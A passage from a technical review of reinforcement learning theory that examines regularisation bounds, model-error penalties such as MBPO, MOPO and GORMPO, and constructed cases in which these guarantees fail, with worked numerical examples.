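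This version of the argument has two requirements that a planning agent may not meet. The estimates must approximate the values of μ, whereas TD-MPC2 and its regularised successors estimate the values of the learned policy. The errors must also be well behaved in the states that π visits, because the lemma applies to those states. An agent could learn Q^μ and avoid out-of-distribution actions by using the recorded next action in each target instead of the learned policy's proposal. But the data would still contain little information about states that only π reaches.

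Swapping the two policies in the lemma reverses both requirements. The loss then equals a discounted sum, over the states that μ visits, of the difference between E_μ Q^π and E_π Q^π. The single-decision cap applies to each term, provided π is the exact regularised maximiser for the current estimate. This form suits an agent that estimates its own policy's values, and averages the errors only over the reference policy's states and actions. However, a good fit to the data no longer ensures small errors, because the targets contain estimates for actions that π proposes but the data may lack.

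With exact values, the cap is zero and the regularised policy is at least as good as μ. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) uses a related fact to prove steady improvement. Subtracting the penalty from the reward at every step leaves μ's return unchanged, because its penalty is zero, and cannot raise any other policy's return. A policy with a higher penalised return than μ therefore also has a higher true return. Serra-Gomez and colleagues proved that alternating exact evaluation with exact regularised improvement converges to the policy with the highest penalised return. Their proof assumes finitely many actions and a bounded divergence from the planner's distribution, and it does not account for errors in the estimates.

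### Two gaps between the cap and a planning agent

The cap limits the loss of the learned policy, but the planner chooses the actions, and it can earn up to 194ε less than that policy even with an exact model and search, where ε is the largest value error at any state. Adding 194ε to the cap gives a guarantee for the planner, but this guarantee depends on the largest error, which the regularised argument had avoided. If the learned policy loses at most 7 points against μ and ε is 0.1, the planner can lose up to 26.4 points. A KL penalty on the learned policy alone can remove the 194ε term only by making the value estimates more accurate.

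The training objective can also differ from the one in the derivation. Lin and colleagues began with a fixed limit on KL(π ‖ μ) but trained the policy to maximise

E_π[Q − α log π + β log μ]

When α equals β, this is the usual objective. When α is smaller, the policy has less reason to keep its choices spread out, and repeating the derivation adds (β − α)(H(μ) − H(π)) to the cap. H is the entropy, the average of −log probability, which is high for a policy that spreads its choices widely. In the hundred-action example, log μ is the same for every action, so with α = 0 the penalty cannot affect the choice, and the agent takes the overrated action at any β. The penalty works better when μ is a planner's bell-shaped distribution, because log μ falls with distance from the centre, which pulls the policy towards the centre. Lin and colleagues left the penalty off early in training, until the value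 estimates had passed a small threshold, and the cap does not cover that period.

### A cap that ignores the errors

If two policies are close enough, their returns must be close even when the value estimates are worthless. Theorem 4.2 of Lin and colleagues, their lower limit on the distance between the planner and the learned policy, can be rearranged into a cap on the gap in returns:

difference in return ≤ 2 R_max D/(1 − γ)²

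Here R_max is the largest reward, and D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities at any state. In the proof, the chance that the two policies are in different states grows by at most D per step, so after t steps their distributions over states and actions differ by at most (t + 1)D. The discounted sum of t + 1 is 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

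With rewards between 0 and 1, the cap is 20,000D, which is below the largest possible difference of 100 only if the policies differ by less than 0.5% at every state. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to the square root of half the KL divergence, so a KL divergence below 0.00005 would ensure this. In the repeated hundred-action example with β = 10, the policies differ by 0.48% and rewards span 6 points, so the theorem caps the loss at 581. The cap that uses the errors is 7.0, and the actual loss is 2.9.

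Much of this looseness comes from adding up the differences step by step. At D = 0.5%, the sum reaches 100% after 200 steps and keeps growing, although no two distributions can differ by more than 100%. One can instead track the chance that the two policies have chosen the same action at every step so far, which is at least (1 − D)ᵗ⁺¹ if their random choices match as often as possible. The cap then becomes

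R_max D/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − D))]

This bound is 33 at D = 0.5%, 50 at 1% and 84 at 5%. It never exceeds 100, but it still allows a 1% change in behaviour to eliminate half of all possible reward. Such a loss is possible if a single wrong action leads to a state with no further reward, as when a robot falls and cannot get up.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same formula, with ε in place of D, to bound how much return an agent loses by acting at random with probability ε. Their result bounds the return lost because of a restriction, whereas the formula above bounds the harm that a restriction still allows. Both follow because policies that usually agree can differ only so much in return, in either direction.

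### Choosing from a restricted set of policies

Arumugam and colleagues studied agents that plan with an inaccurate model and end up exploiting its errors, which they called planner overfitting. Their remedy was to let the planner choose only from a restricted set of policies. Let ρ be the policy in the set that is truly best, and ρ̂ the one that looks best in the model. Their Theorem 1 limits the loss of ρ̂ against the best policy of all:

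loss of ρ̂ ≤ loss of ρ + 2 × (largest misjudgement of any policy in the set)

A policy's misjudgement is the difference between its return in the model and its return in the real environment. The bound holds because ρ̂ scores at least as high as ρ in the model, so its real return can fall below ρ's by at most the amount the model overestimates ρ̂ plus the amount it underestimates ρ. Each of these errors is at most the largest misjudgement in the set. Enlarging the set can only reduce the first term of the bound and increase the second.

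The theorem concerns errors in predicted transitions, but its proof uses only the true and estimated return of each policy. It therefore also covers wrong value estimates, provided the planner picks the policy with the highest estimated return overall. If the set contains every policy within a certain KL divergence of μ, the loss against μ is at most twice the largest error in estimated return among those policies, however wrong the estimates are for policies farther from μ.

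To put a number on the second term, Arumugam and colleagues used a bound from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues for a model that the agent learns from n samples of each state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the term is at most

[2 R_max/(1 − γ)²] × √(log(2 × states × actions × policies/δ)/(2n))

An environment with ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic policies. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the bound drops below 100 only when n exceeds about 270,000 samples of each state-action pair. Cutting the set from 1,024 policies to one reduces that number only to about 134,000, because the bound depends on the set's size only through a logarithm. This calculation gives little reason to expect that restricting the set of policies would help with realistic amounts of data.

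In experiments, restricting the planner helped with far less data than the theory predicted. Arumugam and colleagues generated random environments with ten states and two actions and learned a model of each from 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten steps, drawing 1,000 datasets of each size. They varied how much randomness the planner had to assume in its own behaviour. An intermediate amount lost the least return, and the best amount fell as the data increased. Planning with a smaller discount factor, the restriction that Jiang and colleagues had studied, gave nearly the same pattern. The bound for that method was lowest at an intermediate restriction only for sample sizes between roughly 50,000 and 900,000, but in the experiments the restriction helped with as few as five trajectories. The theorem describes the trade-off correctly, but its constants are too loose to predict the best amount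 of restriction.

### Limits on probability ratios

A third way to keep policies close is to limit the ratio between their action probabilities. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) considered an agent that learns a world model from its current policy's data and uses the model to improve that policy. They illustrated the danger with a model that predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the true rewards are negative. The current policy almost never visits that region, so the mistake hardly affects the training loss, but the policy that scores best in the model goes there.

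The rule lets one update multiply each action's probability by a factor between 2 − C and C, where C is slightly above 1, and it forbids giving any action a probability of zero. To limit the effect of model errors, the largest factor must also stay below 1/γ, which is about 1.0101 at γ = 0.99. An action that the old policy takes 20% of the time can therefore rise to at most about 20.2%.

The threshold arises from two opposing factors. If no ratio exceeds D, a sequence of t actions can be at most Dᵗ times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, while discounting reduces the weight of what follows by γᵗ. The sum of (γD)ᵗ over all steps is finite only if γD is below 1. Under this condition, Theorem 3 guarantees that the true improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus

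ζ = N × (L_R/γ + K L_P) × [1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)]

N is the average episode length under the old policy. L_R and L_P are the average errors of the predicted rewards and transitions on that policy's data, and K reflects how sharply values can change between nearby states in the model.

The guarantee uses average errors, which training can measure and reduce, instead of the largest error at any state. The limit on the ratio replaces the concentrability coefficient by keeping the new policy from visiting any region much more often than the data do. But the bracket grows quickly near the threshold. At γ = 0.99, it is 200 when the policy does not change, 299 when D is 1.005, and 10,200 when D is 1.01. With episodes of 1,000 steps, perfect transitions and D = 1.005, ζ falls below 100 only if the average reward error is below 0.00033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

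A separate theorem by Delgrange and colleagues covers repeated updates. It assumes that states and actions are finite, that the first policy gives every action some probability, and that the agent knows the true advantage of each action over its current policy. Under these assumptions, repeated updates within the ratio limits never reduce the value and converge to the optimum. Narrow limits slow the agent but don't keep it from reaching the optimum, because each new policy becomes the reference for the next. Since the theorem assumes the agent knows the true advantages, it doesn't cover the value errors that would make an update harmful.

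Their practical algorithm, DeepSPI, replaces the strict limit with clipping from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method. Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio beyond a chosen range, but the ratio can still leave that range. PPO implementations also commonly allow changes of 10% or 20%, far more than the 1% in the theorem. Delgrange and colleagues tested DeepSPI on 57 Atari games, adding randomness by repeating the previous action 30% of the time. DeepSPI scored higher overall than both PPO and a version of PPO that used the same model losses without controlling how those losses moved the policy. It also predicted transitions more accurately.

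These results support combining clipped updates with model learning, but they do not test the theorem's limit or planning. DeepSPI uses its model to shape the agent's internal representation and takes its experience from the real game. A simple variant, DreamSPI, learned its policy from imagined trajectories. It made progress in several games, but its median score was below the baselines. Delgrange and colleagues attributed the low score to DreamSPI's need for fresh data from the current policy, which leaves its model with less to learn from than a replay buffer would provide.

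### When the reference policy moves

Many methods penalise the distance from the previous policy, so the reference moves at every update. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, showed that this type of regularisation averages the value estimates over time. Each update multiplies the previous policy by an exponential of the latest estimate:

πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) exp(Qₖ(s, a)/β)

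After k updates the exponents have added up, and the policy is

πₖ(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(k Q̄(s, a)/β)

where Q̄ is the average of the k estimates so far. If each estimate has an independent error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1 after a hundred updates. Vieillard and colleagues proved a performance bound that depends on this average error, and in which the error carries a factor of 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, that is 100 instead of 10,000.

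Averaging does not reduce a persistent bias. If every estimate of an action's value is 25 points too high, their average is also 25 points too high. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Leverage the Average* (2020), the convergence result holds for independent and centred errors. Overestimates caused by policy mismatch are neither, since they recur from one update to the next and are mostly positive. Vieillard and colleagues acknowledged that some of their assumptions fail for neural networks, and they added extensive experiments for that reason.

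A persistent bias also gains influence as the updates continue. The formula for πₖ is the same as for a single regularised update from π₀ with the average estimate and a strength of β/k, so a hundred updates at β = 100 have the effect of one update at β = 1. Take actions A and B again, with estimates fixed at 20 and 30 and a first policy that takes B 5% of the time. At β = 100, one update barely changes B's probability, but it reaches 13% after ten updates and 99.9% after a hundred. The cap still holds for each update, relative to the policy just before it, while the total loss relative to π₀ approaches that of a greedy agent. Limits on ratios have the same weakness. At a ratio of 1.01 per update, an action can go from 5% to 50% in about 230 updates. (An agent that collects new data with each policy would have time to notice that B is bad.)

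In *Geometric Value Iteration*, Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021) adapted the regularisation strength to the errors during training, which replaces the plain average with a weighted one. They also noted that this kind of penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing, so it places no lasting limit on where the policy ends up. The replay buffer, used as a reference, falls between a fixed reference and a moving one. It changes as the planner acts, but it records the planner's actions, so an overrated action that only the learned policy prefers does not enter the reference.

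A moving reference can still partly protect good actions. *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Jia and Lan, 2026) analyses an algorithm that combines value iteration with penalties for diverging from a moving reference, and that plans with slightly wrong transition probabilities. It proves that the divergence of the optimal policy from the resulting policy stays within a constant times 1/(1 − γ), so the agent never completely rules out an optimal action. The guarantee is numerically weak. If the constant were 1 and γ were 0.99, the bound would be 100, and a KL divergence that large would allow the probability of the best action to fall to e⁻¹⁰⁰, far too low for the agent to try it in practice.

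### What the cap costs

A cap on the loss relative to μ still allows poor performance when μ itself performs poorly. Suppose μ is the mixture of old and new behaviour in a replay buffer, with an expected return of 60, while the current planner's is 90. A guarantee of losing at most 5 points against μ would then allow a learned policy with a return of 55.

To compare the regularised policy with some better policy ν, one can repeat the derivation with ν in place of μ as the rival candidate. For sub-Gaussian errors, the loss in one decision is then at most

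σ²/(2β) + β KL(ν ‖ μ) + (E_μ e − E_ν e)

The last term matters if the estimates underrate ν's actions. As β rises, the first term falls but the second grows. If ν always takes a single action, KL(ν ‖ μ) is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that μ takes that action, so it is 4.6 when p is 1%. With σ = 1 and no underrating, the sum is then smallest at β = 0.33, where it is about 3. An agent cannot compute the best β because it knows neither σ nor how rare the best actions are in its data.

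*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) finds a related difficulty in KL-regularised training of language models on existing data. The paper's guarantee relative to the best regularised policy requires all-policy coverage, meaning that the data must cover the behaviour of every policy the agent could choose. Without that coverage, nothing in the method protects it from overestimates. The paper then makes the method pessimistic by shifting the baseline, the reference level subtracted from each return, so that the data need to cover only the comparison policy.

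Strong regularisation reduces the gain from a correct high estimate as much as the harm from an overestimate. Suppose that the last of the hundred actions really is worth 5, as estimated. The estimates are unchanged, so the regularised policy is too. A greedy agent would gain 3.96 over μ. With β = 1, the agent gains 1.38, or 35% of that. With β = 10, it gains 0.02, or 0.5%. In the original example, β = 10 also left 0.5% of the harm.

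The requirement is stricter over many steps. With σ = 1 and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point over a whole run requires β = 50. With that β, if one action's estimate is 10 points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's rises by only 22%, whether or not the estimate is correct.

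## Proofs that limit reliance on the learned model

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, even those whose consequences the world model predicts correctly. Other methods limit how much the agent relies on simulated experience instead of constraining the policy. Some simulate only a few steps at a time, and others subtract reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong. The numerical examples again use γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and 100.

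### How one-step errors become an error in return

The proofs build on the simulation lemma, which compares a policy's return in the learned model with its return in the real environment. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces the lemma to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh.

Let Wⱼ be the return of a run that takes its first j steps in the model and all later steps in the real environment. W₀ is the true return, and as j grows, Wⱼ approaches the return in the model. The runs behind Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ only at step j, which the first takes in reality and the second in the model. This changes the reward at that step and the state from which the run continues, so

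Wⱼ₊₁ − Wⱼ = γʲ E[r̂ − r] + γʲ⁺¹ E[G]

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, and G is the average true value of the next state according to the model, minus the average true value of the next state in reality. Adding up the differences gives

return in the model − true return = Σ γʲ E[(r̂ − r) + γG]

where the averages run over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. The equation is exact, but G depends on the true value function, which the agent doesn't know. The proofs therefore replace G with an upper limit. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most εₘ in total variation, and values span 100 points, then G is at most 100εₘ. With exact rewards, the error in return is at most 9,900εₘ.

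Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step until it falls, and nothing afterwards. It has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but its model predicts that it never falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 100 in the model and 50.25 in reality. The true value of an upright robot is 50.25 and that of a fallen one is 0, so G is 1% of 50.25, or 0.5025. The lemma gives 0.99 × 0.5025 × 100 = 49.75, which equals the difference between the two returns.

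### Short rollouts

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, used this kind of argument to analyse model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), an algorithm that improves its policy on simulated data. Their first theorem guarantees that the true return is at least the return in the model minus

2γ r_max(εₘ + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π/(1 − γ)

The model error εₘ measures error in predicted next states and rewards, averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits at the time step where this average is largest. The policy shift ε_π is the largest total variation distance between the new policy and the data-collecting policy at any state. The bound includes ε_π as well as εₘ because the new policy may visit states where the model has little data, and the proof assumes nothing about how well the model generalises.

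At γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the two terms sum to 19,800εₘ + 40,000ε_π. A 1% model error alone contributes 198 points, but returns span only 100, so this bound is vacuous, as LOOP's was at the same error. (If rewards ranged from −1 to 1, returns would span 200 points and the bound would be barely informative.) The bound is about four times too large here, since a 1% error at every state can cause a loss of at most 49.75 points when the rewards are exact. The falling robot reaches that limit, so even the best possible bound would allow a loss of about half the return.

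MBPO therefore starts each simulation from a real state in the replay buffer and runs it for only k steps. Let ε′ₘ be the model error on the new policy's states. The theorem for short rollouts, with its two policy terms combined, then subtracts

2 r_max [γᵏ ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k ε′ₘ/(1 − γ)]

A model error of 1% now adds 2 points to the bound for one-step rollouts (k = 1) and 6 for three-step rollouts (k = 3). But the starting states come from the old policy, so a policy shift of 1% still adds 198 points at k = 1 and 194 at k = 3. Lengthening a rollout by one step subtracts 200γᵏε_π from the bound and adds 200ε′ₘ, so it tightens the bound only when the model error is smaller than γᵏ times the policy shift. With a policy shift of 1% and a model error of 0.5%, the best length is about 69 steps, and the bound is still 169.

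An earlier version of the theorem put the model error on new states at εₘ + 2ε_π. Each extra rollout step then adds at least 400ε_π to the error bound and removes at most 200ε_π, so the bound is smallest when the model is not used at all, as Janner and colleagues conceded. To justify using the model, they trained models on one policy's data and measured the prediction error as the policy changed. The error grew as the policy moved further from the original, but it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. The case for short rollouts depends on this measurement, because the theorem does not establish that ε′ₘ is small.

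Neither theorem has a term for errors in a value function. The practical algorithm trains a Q function on the simulated steps, and at k = 1 that function estimates all reward after the first step. Shorter rollouts therefore reduce the effect of model errors but make the agent depend more on its value estimates.

Total variation is uninformative for models that predict a single next state, such as TD-MPC2's. Timor and colleagues instead measure the distance between the predicted and the real next state. Their bound holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, where L_f and L_π limit how much the dynamics and the policy magnify small differences in their inputs. At γ = 0.99, this condition therefore allows a difference between two states to grow by at most about 1% per step, and a robot losing its balance would violate it.

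The bound held in tests on 525 simulated control problems with deterministic dynamics. At the median, it was about 65 times the actual error in return. In the tightest cases, the error reached 99.9% of the bound, so a better proof could not improve the constants much without further assumptions.

### The worst overestimate among all policies

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset, so an overestimate can persist throughout training. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) analysed which guarantees are possible for such an agent.

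Let J(π) be a policy's true return and Ĵ(π) its estimated return, and suppose the agent chooses the policy π̂ with the highest estimate. By the argument behind Arumugam and colleagues' theorem, the agent's loss against any comparison policy π is at most the underestimate of π, J(π) − Ĵ(π), plus the overestimate of π̂, Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂). Since the agent might choose any policy, the only general limit on the second term is the largest overestimate among all policies. Buckman and colleagues concluded that a guarantee for this agent may require data that are informative about every policy, including thousands of bad ones.

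A pessimistic agent subtracts an allowance u(π) that is at least as large as the error in Ĵ(π), and picks the policy with the highest remainder. Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − u(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − u(π) ≥ J(π) − 2u(π)

The bound now depends only on uncertainty about the comparison policy, not the chosen one, so the agent can perform nearly as well as any good policy that the data cover well.

Suppose one policy has an estimated return of 80, accurate to within 2 points, and another has an estimate of 90, accurate to within 75. If the second policy's true return is 20, an agent that trusts the estimates chooses it and loses about 60 points. A pessimistic agent scores the two policies at 78 and 15 and chooses the first. It would also choose the first if the second policy's true return were 95, and would then forgo about 15 points.

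### Subtracting model error from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, used the simulation lemma to turn this principle into an algorithm. Their agent has an error estimator u(s, a) and learns its policy in the model with the reward

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

The weight λ applies to model error, unlike β, which applies to departures from a reference policy. If u is at least the model's total variation error and values span 100 points, then λ = 99 is large enough that, by the simulation lemma, every policy's penalised return is at most its true return.

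Let ε_u(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along a simulated run of π. The model's return can underrate π by at most λε_u(π), and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. If π̂ has the highest penalised return, then

true return of π̂ ≥ true return of π − 2λε_u(π)

This guarantee holds for every policy π, so π̂ does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate, even if that policy goes outside the data. If the comparison policy has u = 0.01% at every step, π̂ loses at most 2 points relative to it. If u is 1%, the bound is 198 points, which is too large to guarantee anything.

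The proof requires u to be at least as large as the model's error at every state and action, including those with no data. For the falling robot, u must be at least 1%. The penalty is then 0.99 per step and the penalised return is 1, which is a valid lower bound but far below the true return of 50.25. If u were 0.1% instead, the penalised return would be 90.1, which is above the true return and so not a lower bound. Yu and colleagues analyse an ideal estimator, but their implementation derives u from the variance that the learned model predicts, which they describe as a heuristic. This variance can be small even where the model's error is large, which makes u too small.

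The second assumption is that the agent solves the penalised problem exactly. If π̂ falls short of the highest penalised return by κ, the guarantee weakens by κ. In practice the agent uses a learned value function, whose overestimates can make it pick the wrong policy. By Singh and Yee's bound, κ could be as large as 198ξ if the largest value error in the penalised problem is ξ. All the harm from value errors therefore enters MOPO's guarantee through κ. If the model were exact, u could be zero, and the penalty would then do nothing to reduce that harm.

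Kidambi and Netrapalli (2020), in *MOReL*, also built a pessimistic model, in which a policy's return is an approximate lower bound on its true return. MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and ends the simulation with a penalty when a policy reaches an unknown pair. Yu and colleagues argued that their graded penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

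*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that both methods originally assumed the agent knows the reward function, and proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the rewards.

### Data density as a substitute for model error

Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, base the penalty on how common a simulated step is in the data. Their method, GORMPO, fits a density estimator p to pairs of an action and the state that follows it. The penalty is λ times

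u = tanh(max(τ − log p(s′, a), 0))

It is zero where the log density exceeds the threshold τ, and rises towards λ as the density falls.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Rewards are bounded.
- The model error at every state and action is at most C times the average u, plus a constant ε_a.
- The estimated log density is within ε_d of the true one everywhere.
- The predicted reward is within ε_r of the true one everywhere.

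If the agent also solves the penalised problem exactly, its loss against any policy π is at most

2λJ_u(π) + [2λε_d + 198ε_a + 2ε_r]/(1 − γ)

for rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, where J_u(π) is the discounted sum of u along a simulated run of π. The theorem sets λ to 99C. With C = 1, a 1% error in the density estimate costs 198 points, as does an ε_a of 1%, while an error of 0.01 in the predicted rewards costs only 2.

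The second assumption is that the penalty dominates the error. Where data are plentiful, u is zero and ε_a must cover the whole model error, so the bound is vacuous if the model is off by 1% at even one familiar state. The penalty also depends on the next state that the model predicts, so it vanishes if the model wrongly predicts a familiar one. Tumay and colleagues call the density a proxy for coverage, not a direct measure of model accuracy.

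They also say that nobody can verify the third assumption, since the true density is unknown. It fails outright wherever that density is zero, because its logarithm is then minus infinity. (The tanh flattens out at low densities, so a weaker assumption might be enough.)

In their experiments, Tumay and colleagues set the weight λ by tuning instead of taking it from the theorem. They tried six values in the simulated environment itself, for 100 episodes, and chose values between 0.05 and 0.8. With rewards up to 1, λ = 0.8 would satisfy the theorem only if C were about 0.008. The experiments therefore test a density penalty that the guarantee probably does not cover, in an agent tuned with some online access.

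The main benchmark used three simulated robots and datasets from which the researchers had removed 22% to 27.5% of the samples, all from one region. Scores are averages over three training runs, on a scale where 100 is roughly an expert's performance. On HalfCheetah, MBPO scored 63.7 without a penalty and 89.9 with the best density estimator, and the other estimators with reported scores reached at least 80. On Hopper and Walker2d, MBPO failed with or without the penalty, scoring at most 14.1 and 10.1.

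The researchers also added the penalty to MOBILE, an offline method that already penalises disagreement among several models. HalfCheetah rose from 104.0 to 106.0 and Walker2d from 116.0 to 118.0, but these gains are small given only three runs. Hopper rose from 95.2 to 113.0, but its standard deviation without the penalty was 24.5, a spread that one failed run out of three would produce. With one of the estimators, Walker2d fell to 49.2. Choosing the best of five noisy averages also favours the penalty, just as taking the maximum of noisy value estimates gives too high a value.

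More accurate density estimates did not always produce better policies. On Hopper, the estimator that best recognised unfamiliar samples left MOBILE's score at about 95, while a diffusion model that recognised them poorly reached 113.0. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model assigned such low densities that the penalty stayed near its maximum. If so, a consistently high penalty helped more than the accurate density estimates the theorem relies on.

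### Handing over to the value function

Gupta and Lee (2026), in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, use a density signal to decide how much of a simulated trajectory to trust. They modify DreamerV3, an online agent that trains its policy and value function on simulated trajectories, here 14 steps long. Leaving aside predicted episode endings, the value target at step t is

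Gₜ = r̂ + γ[(1 − wg)V + wgGₜ₊₁]

where V is the value estimate at the next state, w is 0.95 and g is a gate between 0 and 1. An open gate continues the simulated return. A closed one ends it and uses V for everything that follows. A hard gate is either open or closed, while a soft gate can take any value between.

The gate closes when a running total falls below a threshold. The total tracks whether an auxiliary network's vector field spreads nearby states apart, which would lower their density. It starts at zero on every trajectory, so it does not reflect whether the first state was already unfamiliar. Gupta and Lee describe it as a heuristic diagnostic and do not claim it bounds the model's error.

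Closing a gate has a different effect from ending a simulation in a pessimistic model. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its method of cutting off unreliable simulations amounts to planning in a MOReL-style model, where the agent earns nothing after the cut. If a state beyond the cut is worth 5 but is estimated at 30, this method counts it as 0, while a density-guided boundary puts the full 30 into the target.

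Gupta and Lee disclose that Google's Gemini helped draft the initial theorems and proofs, and say that they reviewed, re-derived and verified all of them. One theorem correctly states that repeated updates with gated targets converge to a unique value function. That function is the policy's value in the learned model, regardless of the gates, because a function that already satisfies V = E[r̂ + γV′], where V′ is its value at the next state, makes both parts of the gated target agree. The theorem therefore offers no protection from model error. Closing the gates also slows convergence. With their γ of 0.997 and unlimited simulation, halving the error takes about 12 rounds with open gates and 231 with closed ones.

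According to a second theorem, closing gates earlier never increases the variance of the target. The proof accounts for the randomness of later simulated steps, which does shrink, but omits the term that contains the value estimate at the next state. Suppose a simulated step leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the simulated return is exactly 10 from both. If the value function assigns 0 to one and 30 to the other, closing the gate raises the variance from zero (at w = 1) to about 220. The theorem thus fails when value estimates are erratic, which is when an agent most needs protection from them. Gupta and Lee acknowledge that they cannot guarantee policy improvement, because their signal does not bound the model's error and the value estimate at a boundary may be wrong.

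Their main experiment compared the unmodified agent with versions using each kind of gate on five tasks, with ten training runs each. The returns near the end of training were as follows.

| Task | Unmodified | Hard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 945.6 ± 26.9 | 944.2 ± 27.5 | 951.3 ± 24.2 |
| Walker Run | 667.1 ± 45.7 | 743.5 ± 46.6 | 723.4 ± 29.9 |
| Cheetah Run | 653.1 ± 57.2 | 790.1 ± 44.3 | 815.6 ± 30.1 |
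| Finger Turn Hard | 822.5 ± 54.3 | 923.7 ± 93.6 | 824.6 ± 84.5 |
| Pong | 20.0 ± 1.1 | 20.5 ± 0.5 | 20.8 ± 0.6 |

The gains on Cheetah Run are large compared with the spread between runs, but the gates may not account for all of them. An agent that trained the auxiliary networks without using the gates also beat the unmodified agent on Cheetah Run, and it finished close to the hard-gated agent on Walker Run. In the runs where Gupta and Lee plot simulation length, the gates became active only after 200,000 steps. If the main runs used the same setting, the gates cannot explain the hard-gated agent's lead of 367 to 254 on Walker Run at 100,000 steps.

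Fixed cut-offs of six steps on Cheetah Run and five on Walker Run did not perform as well as the hard gate. This suggests that choosing the cut-off separately for each trajectory helps, although the Walker Run comparison also removed the auxiliary networks. In the plotted Cheetah Run example, the hard gate shortened the usable simulation from 14 steps to about 5.5, which later rose to 6.7. The value function therefore contributed more to each target, but the experiments did not measure how accurate its estimates were.

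## Constructed cases in which the guarantees fail

These guarantees hold only if the agent's errors, simulations and search meet certain conditions. Researchers have built simple problems that each violate one of these conditions. In the four cases below, the agent never visits the state it overrates, its simulations stop too early, its errors take extreme values, or its planner misses the good plans.

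### An error the planner never visits

In the six-state world of Lin and colleagues, a one-step planner that starts on the left never corrects its overestimate of a terminal state's value, and the error then misleads it when it starts on the right. A reduced version with invented numbers shows how large the resulting loss can be. Two terminal states, Good and Bad, are worth 10 and 2, but the agent estimates 10 and 12. Moving from Left to Bad gives a reward of −5, and every other move gives 0. Without discounting, the planner's scores are as follows.

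| Start | Score for Good | Score for Bad | Choice | True return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 7 | Good | 10 | 0 |
| Right | 10 | 12 | Bad | 2 | 8 |

A thousand starts on the left leave the estimate of 12 unchanged. The agent then loses 8 points on each of its first few starts on the right. If every visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 2, it falls to 11.0, 10.1 and 9.3, so the agent chooses correctly from the fourth start on the right onwards, after losing 24 points in total. But if training had ended before the agent started on the right, it would lose 8 points every time it started there.

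This case violates the assumption that a small error on the training data means a small error wherever the agent acts. The average error is zero on data from the left. Bounds that use the largest error at any state still hold, since that error is 10 and the loss is only 8, but the data contain no evidence of this error. A KL penalty does not help either, because the buffer contains no decisions made at Right to serve as reference behaviour, and the planner takes the value of 12 directly from the value function.

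In Lin and colleagues' example, a greedy agent visits Bad and corrects the error. In the reduced version, it would do so only if its estimate for the move from Left to Bad left out the penalty of 5. If the Q function included the penalty, the move's estimated value would be 7, and the greedy agent would avoid Bad just as the planner does. The two agents can differ only where Q(s, a) does not match the reward plus the value of the next state, which is most likely for moves the agent has never tried.

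Real agents vary their behaviour more than this one. TD-MPC2's planner, for example, keeps the standard deviation of its action distribution at or above 0.05. At that minimum, the agent tries small variations of a movement but seldom a different movement. How long an error lasts in a trained agent therefore depends on how often the agent leaves its usual paths.

### Simulations that stop too early

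An agent can also fail to correct an error in a state it visits constantly. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn a model from a fixed dataset and then train on short simulated runs of k steps, each starting from a state in the dataset. Each update moves the value estimate at one state toward a target that includes the estimate at the next state.

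The last state of a run appears in the data only as a next state. This does no harm if other runs reach that state before their last step, because those runs supply updates for it. But there are some states that no policy can reach from the dataset in fewer than k steps, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states. Training uses the values of these states in the targets for other states but never updates those values directly.

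To isolate the problem, Sims and colleagues gave the agent the true dynamics of a simple world in which it moves a point around a plane. The point starts in a square that extends from −2 to 2 in both directions, and each action is added to its position. Full episodes last 30 steps, but training uses runs of 10. If an action can move the point by at most 1 along each axis, the point can get up to 11 from the centre along each axis in nine steps and up to 12 in ten. The edge-of-reach states therefore form a frame one unit wide, which makes up 16% of the reachable area.

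The agent improved for about 25 rounds of training. Its policy then began to favour states and actions it had not tried, whose estimated values could be too high. After about 160 rounds it was reaching the edge-of-reach states. From then on its value estimates grew without limit and its performance collapsed. The final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary point on the edge.

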